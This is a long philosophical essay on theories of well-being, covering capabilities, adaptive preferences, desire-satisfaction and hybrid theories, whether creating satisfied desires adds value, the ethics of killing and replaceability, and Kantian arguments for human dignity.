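Sen's remedy is to look at what people can do and be. He calls the living conditions a person can achieve "functionings" and her ability to achieve them "capabilities". He compares two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that the richer one has the lower standard of living. Comparing their incomes would not show this, and asking how satisfied each of them felt might not either.

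Nussbaum went further and listed ten capabilities that she thinks governments should guarantee every citizen: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks people should be free not to use them. A woman who fasts for religious reasons is as hungry as one who has no food, but only the woman without food lacks the capability to be well nourished. So a government that followed the list would build a clinic in a village that had never asked for one, but would not make anyone use it.

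### What desire theorists can reply

One reply is that such people would want more if they knew more. This fits the malnourished women well. After a government programme taught them about health and hygiene, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and began to protect their food from flies.

It fits Jayamma less well, since she knew what the men earned. Low expectations are also sometimes correct. Nussbaum cites the economist Gary Becker, who argued that when employers and teachers believe a group is less productive, its members invest less in their own education and become less productive as a result. A woman who thinks schooling will get her nowhere may be right, because nobody would hire her afterwards, and in that case telling her the facts will not change her mind.

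In the essay where he excluded sadistic preferences, Harsanyi required that the person have the facts and also be in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum answers that terror and a habit of thinking oneself worthless clearly aren't conducive to it, but that requiring freedom from fear and a sense of one's own dignity builds a good deal of an objective theory into the test. In her example, a women's organisation in Ahmedabad shows poor women videos of others like them working as health workers and film-makers, and the viewers become more confident and start to want more for themselves. Violent pornography can also change what women think they may expect. Nussbaum doubts that we could call the first change a correction and the second a corruption without relying on a view about what is good for women.

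A better reply is that these women already have plenty of frustrated desires. Vasanti wanted the beatings to stop but didn't expect them to. Even if she preferred staying with her husband to destitution, she may not have preferred it to living safely on her own. Jayamma may not have longed for equal pay, but she presumably wanted more money and less exhausting work. The women without clean water surely wanted their children to be well. On any desire theory, these frustrated desires made their lives go worse.

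Desire theorists can also agree with Sen that satisfying a few modest desires is no great success. Suppose a deprived woman has desires with a total intensity of 10, all satisfied. Another woman, with better opportunities, has desires with a total intensity of 40, of which 30 is satisfied and 10 frustrated. Heathwood's formula gives the first woman 10 and the second 30 − 10 = 20. The deprived woman would therefore probably have been better off with the other woman's opportunities, even if she does not want them now.

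But frustrated ambitions can reverse the result. If the second woman satisfies 24 and is frustrated in 16, she scores only 8, although she has satisfied more than twice as much as the first. By the same reasoning, teaching the village women about hygiene made them worse off for as long as they wanted clean water and couldn't get it. What followed may have made up for this, but if the officials had ignored them forever, the theory implies that they might have been better off not knowing. The wife who narrates Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", which Nussbaum quotes, similarly says that if a woman cannot change the rules she lives under, total neglect may be less painful for her than seeing the injustice of it. But she is talking about pain, and she eventually leaves her husband.

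In a case of Thomas Nagel's, which Heathwood discusses, the person has no hidden desires. A brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented baby, and a custodian satisfies every desire he has left. Nagel says that most people would think this a grave misfortune for the man himself, although he doesn't mind it. A desire theorist can usually agree, because without the injury the man would have satisfied many more desires. But if he had large ambitions and had been disappointed in them, the theory may imply that the injury did him good, although very few people would want it for someone they loved.

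This is probably the strongest evidence that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. Nussbaum's examples are less decisive, because her main question is whether people's preferences are a good basis for constitutional guarantees. Jayamma's wages were unjust whether or not fairer ones would have made her life go better, so a desire theorist about well-being can condemn them too. Nussbaum would reply that deprivation distorts preferences, and that this makes them a bad measure of people's quality of life as well as a bad guide to justice.

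### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

Adapting to one's limits isn't always regrettable. Nussbaum mentions a child who wants to fly like a bird and gives up the idea, which saves him a lifetime of frustration. She thinks we need an account of what people have a right to expect in order to distinguish him from Jayamma. But then somebody has to judge other people's preferences, often from a position of much greater wealth and power. The philosopher Serene Khader complains that Nussbaum relies on striking examples without a clear definition, and that Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list is elitist. Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences may be reasoning carefully about their situation. For example, a woman who eats only after her husband and sons may be protecting her place in a household she can't afford to leave.

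Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. It must let them live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's approach does by offering opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. It must also treat them as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's approach fails here, because a government that endorses a list of what makes a life fully human tells anyone who disagrees that she is wrong about her own life. According to Terlazzo, a citizen can accept the rule that each American state has two senators without believing any moral doctrine, whereas the claim in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal separates those who hold the true belief from those who don't.

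Nussbaum says that her list of capabilities is only a basis for political agreement among people with different ideals. Terlazzo doubts that Nussbaum keeps to this, since Nussbaum also says that the capabilities have value in themselves. Either way, the objection is about what a government may declare. Terlazzo accepts that private individuals may think each other mistaken about the good, and a list could be correct even if no state should endorse it.

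Terlazzo proposes, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), judging the options a person had and not the option she prefers. If two women want to stay at home, and only one of them ever had the chance to study or take a job, we can question the other's preference without saying anything is wrong with staying at home. This is more respectful, but we must still judge which missing options matter, since nobody thinks the boy who can't fly is deprived. It also leaves open whether the woman who had no options would benefit from a job she doesn't want.

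### Theories that require both

If good things are not enough, as Henry's case suggests, and neither is wanting, as the sadist's suggests, perhaps a person's good requires both, as hybrid theories hold. Parfit raised this possibility, suggesting that hedonists and list theorists had each mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Joseph Raz, Susan Wolf and Robert Adams as other sources for this kind of theory. Raz thinks a person's well-being depends largely on wholehearted success in worthwhile pursuits. Wolf holds that meaning is an important part of a good life and requires active engagement in projects of worth. Shelly Kagan has explored a view close to Adams's, in which well-being consists in enjoying the good.

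A simple way to represent such a theory is to multiply how much someone enjoys a thing by how much the thing is worth. If either number is zero, so is the benefit. Another way is to multiply the enjoyment by one plus the worth, so that enjoying something worthless still counts for a little. With invented numbers, the two versions give these results:

| | Enjoyment | Worth | Enjoyment × worth | Enjoyment × (1 + worth) |
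|---|---|---|---|---|
| The botanist's discoveries | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Henry's entomology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting grass | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ajay's evening drink | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Watching a torture | 10 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

On the stricter version, the sadist, the grass-counter and Henry get no benefit, which is why hybrid theories attract people. But Ajay, who savours a drink every night before bed, gets no benefit either, and it is hard to believe that a harmless idle pleasure does him no good. On the looser version he benefits a little, but so does the grass-counter. If what the two men enjoy is equally worthless, no formula that uses only enjoyment and worth can imply that Ajay benefits and the grass-counter does not.

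It may be better to accept the looser version and say that the grass-counter benefits from his counting, though less than the botanist benefits from her work. Most people who pity him could probably accept that. The looser version is close to Feldman's hedonism, in which pleasures count for more when their objects deserve to be enjoyed, and it likewise needs an account of where the figures for worth come from.

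Hybrid theorists also have to decide whether a benefit requires wanting or enjoyment. Reichlin points out that people who have always been free seldom take pleasure in their freedom and notice its worth only when they lose it. If a benefit requires enjoyment, their freedom did them no good before they lost it, except through the other things it let them enjoy. If a benefit requires only wanting, and people can want to stay free without thinking about it, their freedom benefited them all along.

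Adaptive preferences are awkward for hybrid theorists in much the same way as for desire theorists. On their view, a girl who neither wants to go to school nor enjoys it gains nothing from her lessons in themselves. Hybrid theorists can say that she would be better off if she went and came to love learning, but not that the lessons are already good for her. They also need an account of harm. If nothing harms a person unless she minds it, malnutrition doesn't harm someone who is content with it, except through its effects. But if some things harm her whether or not she minds them, it is odd that nothing can benefit her unless she wants or enjoys it.

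### Being wrong about one's own good

Some people resist objective lists because they fear what others would do with them. Critics call the lists elitist because they imply that certain things are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Crisp replies that a theory could be elitist and true without giving anyone a right to interfere in other people's lives.

Desire theorists, too, need to distinguish what is good for a person from what we may force on him. Informed-desire theorists believe that Ron is wrong about which medicine serves his interests, and even an actual-desire theorist believes that we would do the thirsty man a favour by holding him back from the river. Harsanyi would let us refuse to buy an alcoholic a drink but not restrain him. He allows force only if the damage would otherwise be utterly intolerable or would seriously affect innocent bystanders. An objective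 list theorist could adopt the same rule.

List theorists can also object that interference reduces well-being if they put autonomy on the list, as Griffin, Hooker and Reichlin do. If it is good for a person to run her own life on the basis of her own reflection, then forcing her to do something takes away one good to provide another, and will often leave her worse off. An objective list is therefore less authoritarian than it first appears.

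But autonomy raises the same question as the other items, because some people don't want it. Reichlin notes that making decisions makes some people very anxious, and he thinks autonomy is worth less to them, though still something. Suppose a thoughtful woman joins a religious order so that she will never have to plan her own life again. If autonomy is good for her whether or not she wants it, she has given up something valuable, even if she gains more in peace and friendship. Both sides can agree that she was entitled to choose, but a desire theorist will say that she may have given up nothing of value.

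Autonomy's place on the list cannot fully explain that entitlement. If stopping her would take away 3 units of autonomy and bring her 5 units of other goods, stopping her would be right according to a theory that only adds up benefits. Most people would still think it wrong to stop her, and the reason must be something other than the benefit she gets from choosing for herself.

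## Do satisfied desires make it good that a life begins or continues?

The woman who gave up planning her own life may, after some years in her religious order, want only what the order provides. All her desires would then be satisfied, but the order would have given her many of them. Desire theorists disagree about whether this makes her life better. Satisfying a desire may add something good to a life, or it may only remove a lack that came with the desire.

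### The addictive drug

Parfit imagines offering to improve the life of someone who believes that we should add up satisfied desires. He would inject her with an addictive drug, and from then on she would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if she didn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit would give her ample supplies, so she would never have to wait that long. Otherwise, she would spend her days as if she had never taken the drug.

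Suppose the addict's craving each morning has an intensity of 8, and the drug satisfies it. She would rather not be an addict, but she minds only mildly, since her only inconvenience is carrying the drug around. If that frustrated desire counts for 1 unit a day, a theory that subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones implies that the drug makes her 7 units better off each day, or 2,555 a year. Parfit finds it implausible that she is better off at all.

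We could try leaving out any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that agony isn't bad for the person who feels it. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop, but she would much prefer not to have that desire, since on Parfit's account she would not be in pain without it.

He proposes counting only her global desires, which are about her life as a whole or a part of it considered as a whole. This excludes her separate cravings each morning, because she has already taken them into account in preferring not to be an addict.

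Heathwood asks why one morning's injection isn't a part of the addict's life that she can consider as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible. She strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it as she gets it, yet she is supposed to feel no pleasure. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it at the time. If she does enjoy the injections, Heathwood thinks the drug is no worse than a harmless new food that a friend introduces her to and that she then craves and eats every day.

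This is a good reply if the drug is enjoyable. If it isn't, Heathwood can use his distinction between pursuing something and being attracted to it, and say that a craving without attraction doesn't count. Either way, he avoids saying that injections she doesn't enjoy benefit her. But a hedonist will suspect that enjoyment explains the benefit, and that her desire matters only because it usually comes with enjoyment.

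Parfit has another argument for counting only global desires. He compares fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement with an indefinitely long life in which each day contains a few small pleasures. If we add up satisfactions, the long life's total eventually exceeds that of the fifty years, as the oyster's total exceeded the human's. But Parfit would globally prefer the fifty years.

Heathwood replies by describing a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95% as good at every moment. Most of us would prefer each life to the one before. After ninety steps, a year is only about 1% as good as a year in the first life (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01). Someone who prefers every step, but also prefers the first life to the last, has inconsistent global preferences. A theory based on these preferences would imply that the first and last lives are each better than the other.

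### New desires and existing ones

In 1989 Brian Barry suggested a different way to avoid such results. He was replying to Rawls's complaint that people who value satisfaction must be ready to give up their convictions and loyalties whenever new ones would bring more of it. Barry thought that satisfying desires is valuable because it gives people what they actually want. Someone who holds this view is "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

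Barry's view fits the idea that a person's good should suit her, which is one of the main attractions of desire theory. Rosati points out that hypnosis or indoctrination could make someone care about almost anything. Those things would not suit her, because somebody would have changed her to fit them.

New desires often seem to benefit people. We do a friend a favour by introducing her to a hobby she comes to love, and a person who cares about hardly anything seems to be missing a great deal. It seems bad for someone to acquire a strong desire she can never satisfy. If new frustrated desires make a life worse, we need a reason to deny that new satisfied desires make it better.

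Barry's view is also hard to state exactly. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. We may doubt that the hypnosis did her any good, but now that she wants the book, giving it to her surely does her good. A friend who knew the hypnotist's plan and couldn't prevent it would also benefit her by ordering the book in advance.

If we ignore desires with the wrong kind of cause, we have to say that neither gift benefits her. If we ignore future desires, we can't explain why the friend should order the book, or why it is good for a young man to save for an old age he doesn't yet care about. If we instead judge every life she could have led by the desires she actually has, we have to say that, once the hypnotist has succeeded, she would have gained just as much from receiving the book if she had never wanted it.

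In a more ingenious version, whether the desire counts depends on whose point of view we take. It doesn't count from the hypnotist's, because he decides whether it exists, but it does count from the friend's. This gives the right answer for both of them. It also implies that two people who know all the same facts about a woman's life can disagree about how well it is going and both be right.

Dale Dorsey applies the restriction to a person's reasons and not to his well-being. He describes an athlete who can pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that will make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he easily can be. Dorsey grants that the athlete would have more well-being with the pill, but thinks he has no self-interested reason to take it. This is puzzling, since a self-interested reason is supposed to concern the person's well-being. It seems more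 natural to say that the athlete would be better off with the pill but has some other reason to be true to his ambitions, or else that he wouldn't be better off.

How we describe the benefit of satisfying a desire can make new desires look more or less valuable. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, considers Ronnie, who wants to dance. We can say that dancing is good for him because he wants to dance, or that the combination of wanting to dance and dancing is good for him. Van Weelden prefers the first description, because dancing is what appeals to Ronnie. On the second, creating a desire in him and satisfying it seems to give him more of what is good for him. But both descriptions can give the same total well-being, so choosing the first does not settle whether a new taste for dancing makes his life better.

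### Desires as debts

Christoph Fehige's view is simpler and more radical than Barry's. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is exactly as good as not having the desire. He calls this view antifrustrationism, and it also holds that a frustrated desire is worse than no desire.

In one of Fehige's examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Have we done her a favour? If she never learns the tree's colour, we may answer no only because her desire has so little to do with her life. The answer is less obviously no if she travels to Sydney and the tree thrills her.

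Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, similarly concludes that creating and then satisfying a desire is neither good nor bad in itself. He asks when we would want to have a new desire. People take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite because the appetite serves a desire they already have, for a more enjoyable evening. But they don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Singer compares a new desire to a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the desire cancels.

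Thirst may not be a representative example. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) agrees that some desires are like debts, but denies that all of them are. People acquire their ambitions, and if every new ambition puts a person in debt, achieving it can only bring her back to zero. McMahan thinks a desire-based theory of well-being cannot accept this, since it would leave people with no well-being, only different amounts of its opposite. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness. Someone who is halfway through building a boat doesn't usually feel that she would be better off not wanting one.

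### Ninety desires out of a hundred

Suppose a woman has 100 equally strong desires in the course of her life and satisfies 90 of them. Call the theory that counts both satisfactions and frustrations the adding view, and the theory that counts only frustrations the lack view. On the adding view, her life scores

90 − 10 = +80.

On the lack view, it scores

−10.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out general formulas for both views, which also give scores for other lives:

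| Life | Satisfied | Frustrated | Adding view | Lack view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's life | 90 | 10 | +80 | −10 |
| The same, with every desire satisfied | 100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| A life with ten times as many desires | 900 | 100 | +800 | −100 |
| A life with one desire, to stay in bed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| No life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the lack view, a life can never be better than no life at all, and it is worse if even one desire is frustrated. The view also implies that someone who has lost every desire except the desire to lie in bed all day is as well off as anyone can be. Hemmerich presents this as a case of depression, and it is hard to believe that such a person has nothing to gain.

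He also describes a prisoner who longs to be free. She would probably escape if she tried, but a fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove the longing forever. If she would otherwise be equally frustrated inside and outside prison, then on the lack view she should take the pill, because it ends the frustration without any risk.

Singer once suggested raising the scores by starting from a baseline of tolerable frustration. With a baseline of 20, the woman's life scores 20 − 10 = +10. But the person who only wants to stay in bed now scores 20, which is still higher than her score. Hemmerich reports that Singer conceded the baseline seemed ad hoc.

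The adding view has the opposite fault of making improvement too easy. Hemmerich points out that people can have desires that are already certain to be satisfied, such as an adult's desire to live past the age of five. At school he learned of Euler's identity, a beautiful equation, and he has wanted it to be true ever since. If the woman acquires twenty such desires, as strong as her others, her score rises from +80 to +100. A defender can plausibly reply that loving mathematics enriches a life, but it isn't plausible that an adult's desire to live past the age of five does so too.

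Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, objects that on the adding view, a life containing unbearable agony can score higher than a completely untroubled one if the first has enough satisfactions at other times. For example, a life with 1,000 satisfied desires and 900 frustrated ones scores +100, while a quiet life with 50 desires, all satisfied, scores +50. Ajantaival doubts that anything can make up for the worst suffering.

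This is the best point in favour of the lack view, but it supports only a weaker view. We can believe that no number of pleasant evenings makes up for torture and still think that a happy marriage makes up for a few disappointing holidays.

### Is it good to create someone who will be happy?

The lack view has an advantage when we consider people who don't yet exist. Most of us think it wrong to have a child who will live in misery for a year or two and then die, but few think anyone is obliged to have a child because the child would be happy. Singer's ledger explains the difference by counting each desire as a debt until it is satisfied. The parents of the miserable child create desires that nobody can satisfy, so the debts remain, whereas the parents of the happy child create desires that will be satisfied, which leaves things as they were.

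But no real child will satisfy all of their own desires. So the ledger implies that, apart from the effects on others, it is wrong to have even a very happy child, and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer regards this as a serious objection. He imagines a Peopled Universe, in which several billion people lead lives full of love, work, music and knowledge, though they are mortal and don't get everything they want. It seems obvious to him that this universe is better than one that never contains conscious life.

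The ledger can't explain why, so he concludes that some things have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. These may include pleasure, love, friendship and knowledge. He admits that a stubborn defender of the ledger could instead call the empty universe at least as good and say that we are reluctant to agree because we evolved an instinct to have children.

Singer's solution requires giving up the idea that all value comes from satisfying desires. This is a large concession, especially for people drawn to desire theory because it doesn't need a list of objective goods.

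Johann Frick, whose view Ajantaival summarises, thinks that our reasons to care about a person's well-being are conditional on her existing. Similarly, we have reason to keep a promise we have made, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Frick's claim is about what we have reason to do, so it need not imply that the happy child's life is worth nothing. But Ajantaival suggests that we can understand it as a view about minimising violated interests, and every child will have some interests that go unmet. Frick's defenders would then need another reason to think that having children is permissible.

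### A reason to go on living

Even if nobody gains by coming into existence, a person who already exists may have a lot to lose by dying. Bernard Williams called a desire conditional if its satisfaction matters only on the assumption that the person will be alive. A woman's desire for a warm bed tonight may be conditional, in which case it gives her no reason to make sure she is still alive tonight. Williams called a desire categorical if it does give a person a reason to stay alive to satisfy it, such as the woman's desire to finish the history she is writing or to see her daughter grow up.

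It is hard to explain how death frustrates such desires. In Heathwood's formal theory, a desire counts only while the person has it, so if the woman dies suddenly in her sleep, there is never a moment at which she wants to finish her book and can't. The adding view can still explain why her death was bad for her, because she lost the well-being she would have had if she had lived, say another 60 units.

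If the lack view also counts desires only while she has them, it implies that her death was good for her, because it spared her all the frustrations of her remaining years. Its defenders must therefore let desires count after death, so that her desire to finish the book remains frustrated, with nobody now able to satisfy it.

Even this doesn't fully explain why most people would consider the death of a carefree nineteen-year-old a terrible loss for him. If he has hardly any plans beyond the weekend, he leaves few debts of this kind when he dies. The adding view explains the loss easily, because he would have acquired many desires over the next sixty years and satisfied many of them. If only existing desires matter, as Barry suggested, satisfying those later desires does not count as a benefit.

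### Is killing wrong because of what the victim wants?

In 1972 Michael Tooley argued that having a right to something means, roughly, that if you want it, other people are obliged not to deprive you of it. He also held that a being can want to go on existing only if it has some idea of itself as lasting through time, and he concluded that fetuses and newborn babies have no right to life. When he was a preference utilitarian, Singer held that killing someone who prefers to go on living is wrong unless other preferences outweigh hers.

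These accounts have trouble with people who do not want to live at the time they are killed. An unconscious woman does not seem to want anything. A depressed man may want to die, and so may someone whom a cult has taught to look forward to being sacrificed. Killing any of them still seems seriously wrong. Tooley made exceptions for people who would want to live if they were not unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to want to die, but we may wonder what these exceptions have in common.

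Don Marquis used cases like these against desire-based accounts in his 1989 article "Why Abortion Is Immoral". He argued that killing is wrong mainly because it takes away the victim's future, with all its experiences, projects and enjoyments. The depressed man has such a future even though he can't see its value, and so does the unconscious woman. Marquis thought that most fetuses also have one, and that abortion is therefore usually wrong.

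David Boonin answered in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) that desires can explain these cases. A person can have a dispositional desire even when she isn't thinking about it, just as she still knows her own address. The unconscious woman still wants to live in this sense. For the depressed man and the cult member, Boonin appeals to the desires they would have if we corrected for the distorting effects of their condition. We already reason this way about the thirsty man at the polluted river, who would not want to drink if he knew what was in the water. But Boonin thinks that a fetus without organised activity in its cortex has no desires to correct.

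Boonin's reply covers all three cases, but correcting desires brings back a familiar problem. The depressed man would want to live once his mood lifted, presumably because his future would be worth having. Marquis can then say that this future makes it wrong to kill him, and that the corrected desire is only a sign of its value. Boonin can reply that the future matters to the man because he still cares about things, however badly depression has distorted what he cares about.

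To decide between them, we need a case in which someone has a future but no desires, not even hidden ones. McMahan mentions a thought experiment by Williams that comes close. Suppose you learn that over the next hour you will lose every belief, desire, memory and character trait but stay conscious, and that someone will then torture you. It still seems rational to be afraid. If so, what happens to you can matter for your sake even after all your present desires are gone, which favours Marquis's view, at least about pain.

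But it is harder to believe that you would lose as much by dying after that hour as you would by dying now. McMahan holds that the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely her mind now is connected with her mind then. He gives no figures, but suppose we multiply the two, and that an adult and a newborn each have a future worth 100. If the adult's connection to that future is 0.9 and the baby's is 0.05, their interests in continuing to live come to 90 and 5. This would explain why the carefree nineteen-year-old loses so much, since he would remember his youth and keep much of his character. It also makes the baby's interest very weak, which people who agree with Marquis will find as hard to accept as Tooley's conclusion.

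### Could someone else take her place?

If what matters is how much satisfaction or happiness exists, it may not matter who has it. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by saying that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for it than the pig, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. On this argument, animals are like containers for something valuable, so killing one does no harm as long as another animal with as much satisfaction or happiness replaces it.

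Singer does not think the argument justifies factory farming, because the animals' lives are so bad. He also insists that if it holds for animals, it must hold for humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents who have a clone of their child reared as an organ donor, with a mind that never develops beyond an infant's. The clone lives happily until someone painlessly kills it, and the proceeds pay for more clones. A modern Stephen could say that the clone has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs.

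Singer believes that self-aware beings are different because they want to go on living, and that the birth of someone else doesn't make up for frustrating that desire. It is unclear which animals this view protects. A reply published with his chapter points out that a cow walking towards greener grass has a desire about the future, though only the near future.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart doubted that Singer could protect even people in this way. Singer allowed that other people's preferences might outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace the old ones, couldn't outweigh that desire too. On the adding view, there seems to be no reason why they couldn't. If we painlessly kill a woman who would have had another 60 units of well-being, and replace her with someone who will have 80, the total rises by 20.

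This is why Singer adopted the ledger. If satisfying the new person's desires only cancels the debts those desires created, it can't compensate for frustrating the woman's desire to live. But Singer also needed values that don't depend on preferences, to explain why it is permissible to have children at all. McMahan thinks these two positions conflict. If the love and happiness in a child's life can outweigh the desires the child will fail to satisfy, then enough love and happiness in new lives can outweigh one woman's desire to go on living. But if love and happiness can never outweigh a frustrated desire, it is wrong to have the child.

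McMahan thinks that satisfying desires is good, and that our reasons to protect an existing person's interests are much stronger than our reasons to create new people. This view rules out replacing one person with another who would be slightly better off, but not replacing her with many new people. If her remaining 60 units count ten times over, they come to 600, which is outweighed by the 660 units of eleven new people with 60 each. A larger multiplier would only increase the number of new people needed.

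He therefore rejects utilitarianism and accepts a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't consider the constraint absolute, but he believes that in practice we could never justify killing one person to make room for others. He thinks the strength of the constraint depends on what kind of mind the victim has, not on how badly she wants to live.

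## Do people matter because of their desires, or do desires matter because of people?

McMahan's constraint protects a woman however much or little she wants to go on living. One explanation is that desires matter only because the people who have them matter. On this proposal, the worth of the person is a firmer basis for ethics than a better theory of well-being. The idea comes mainly from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who contrasted dignity with price.

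Theunissen explains in *The Value of Humanity* that whatever has a price, in Kant's sense, has only relative value. We can compare it with other things and replace it with an equivalent, as when someone loses an umbrella and buys another just as good. Dignity is absolute value, which does not come from a thing's relation to anything else. If people have dignity, it is a mistake to ask whether a new person with more well-being could make up for a woman we had killed, because the question treats her as something with a price.

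Kant also called people ends in themselves. He meant that we act for their sake and that they limit what we may do in pursuing our goals, not that they are ends in the usual sense of goals we try to bring about. His Formula of Humanity forbids treating anyone merely as a means. It allows a passenger to use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, as long as she does not treat him only as that. By "humanity" Kant meant our rational nature, the capacity to decide for ourselves what to pursue.

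Theunissen points out that calling people ends in themselves does not explain why we should respect them, because to be an end in itself is to be something that others must respect. Kant's followers still need an argument that people have dignity.

### From choosing to being worth something

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the best-known modern argument, which she first published in 1986. Applied to Harsanyi's Peter, who chose history over mathematics, it goes roughly like this:

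1. Peter cannot decide to become a historian unless he takes this to be a good thing to do.
2. He is drawn to history, but the things people are drawn to are not valuable just as such.
3. So something else must explain why he takes history to be good. The explanation is that he credits himself with the power to make his ends worth pursuing by rationally choosing them.
4. In doing so, he places a value on himself as someone who can choose.
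5. He has this power because he is human, and not because he is Peter, so he must recognise it in every other human being.

The second step departs from desire theory, because it denies that wanting something is enough to make it good.

Critics of the fourth step objected that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. Nobody would value anything without oxygen, but that doesn't give oxygen dignity. Korsgaard now answers that she doesn't need the general principle. Valuing a person partly means treating what they care about as worth caring about. Peter treats history as worth his effort only because it matters to him, so he already treats himself as we treat people we value.

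They also asked why Peter could not value only his own humanity. Korsgaard replies by distinguishing a valuable property from a standing. Peter might value and take care of his own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. But if he says that he may vote because he is a citizen, he cannot deny that another citizen may vote too. She thinks humanity is a standing, like citizenship, and that it entitles whoever has it to decide what is worth pursuing.

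Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) reaches the fourth step by another route, which Stern's *The Value of Humanity* (2011) sets out. To act for a reason, a person must see her impulse as fitting a description under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "historian". She needs such descriptions because she is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons, so she must also value herself as that kind of being. Stern prefers a second version, and he thinks some form of the argument can be made to work. The argument is meant to show only that anyone who acts must value her own humanity, not that humanity has value from the point of view of the universe. Korsgaard compares values to colours, which we can see but could not find by opening the head of someone who sees them.

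### Could things matter even if we did not?

In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels says he thinks the argument in the 1996 book shows much less than Korsgaard needs. The argument relies on the claim that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and Rachels points out that the word "we" obscures a difficulty. Peter takes history to be important because it is important to Peter, and at most it follows that Peter is important to Peter. People also don't always reason this way, since someone may think it important to end poverty simply because poverty is bad. And a nihilist, who believes that nothing matters, can say that Peter is wrong to take anything to be important.

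The comparison with citizenship helps answer the worry that Peter matters only to himself, but an egoist can still resist it. He can say that each person has reason to pursue her own ends and no reason to help with anyone else's. This position is consistent, since it gives everybody the same standing, but that standing is much weaker than the one Kant had in mind. Korsgaard would reply that when we choose something, we expect others not to interfere, and to help if we are in need. Her argument has some force against most people, who do expect this, but less against an egoist who is prepared to give up the expectation.

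Rachels also finds it odd that a good person or a good will should be the source of badness, which would follow if things are bad because we rationally despise them. This objection seems weaker, since a legislature that can permit things can also forbid them.

Donald Regan objects to the third step in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003). He agrees with Kant that people who act for reasons need some standard besides their desires. We can criticise one desire in the light of another, but we can then ask whether the whole set is worth acting on, and we can't answer that by appealing to another desire. Kant's standard was the value of rational nature, but Regan thinks we need G.E. Moore's idea of what is simply good. Peter's case suggests why. If neither career had any merit before he chose, he had nothing to deliberate about and could have tossed a coin. And if understanding the past is already worth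 having, Peter need not make it valuable by choosing it. Stern quotes the philosopher John Skorupski, who similarly asks why there might not be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless.

Regan (2004), in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, goes further and doubts that he has any worth of this kind. He says he is not depressed or lacking in self-esteem, but when he looks for some deep worth that would explain why it matters what happens to him, he does not find it. He does think much of what happens in his life is good or bad in itself, and that this affects how others should treat him. His failure to find such worth is not much evidence against dignity, since a person could have worth without being able to find it by looking inward. It is a bigger problem for Korsgaard's claim that everyone who acts must value her own humanity. She would presumably reply that Regan shows he values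 himself whenever he makes an effort for something merely because it matters to him.

Kant may not have made Korsgaard's argument. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant thought people are special because they confer value on what they choose. If Timmermann is right, someone could reject Korsgaard's argument and still accept Kant's view of dignity.

### Wanting something for a person's sake

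In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, David Velleman argues from the meaning of "good for" rather than from choice. He follows Stephen Darwall, who holds that what is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for her sake, that is, out of care for her.

Velleman prefers this definition to simpler ones. If a person's good were whatever it is rational for her to care about, she could never be rationally selfless, because anything she had reason to care about would count as her own good. Counting only the things that require her to exist, as Overvold did with desires, would not solve the problem, because a sacrifice she makes for somebody else requires her to exist and may still be bad for her.

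If Darwall is right, what is good for someone matters only if she matters. *Velleman on Suicide*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a car. Oil is good for the car, but that matters only as long as its owner has a use for the car. If it is going to be scrapped, there is no reason to oil it. Nearly everyone believes that people's well-being matters, so they must also believe that people matter. A person cannot matter only because she is good for someone else, since we would then have to ask why that other person matters. Velleman concludes that each person has a value in herself, which he identifies with Kant's dignity.

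This explains how a woman who is ashamed of having done something vile may come to hate herself and stop caring whether her life goes well or badly. She needn't have changed her mind about what would be good for her, but she no longer thinks she is worth caring about.

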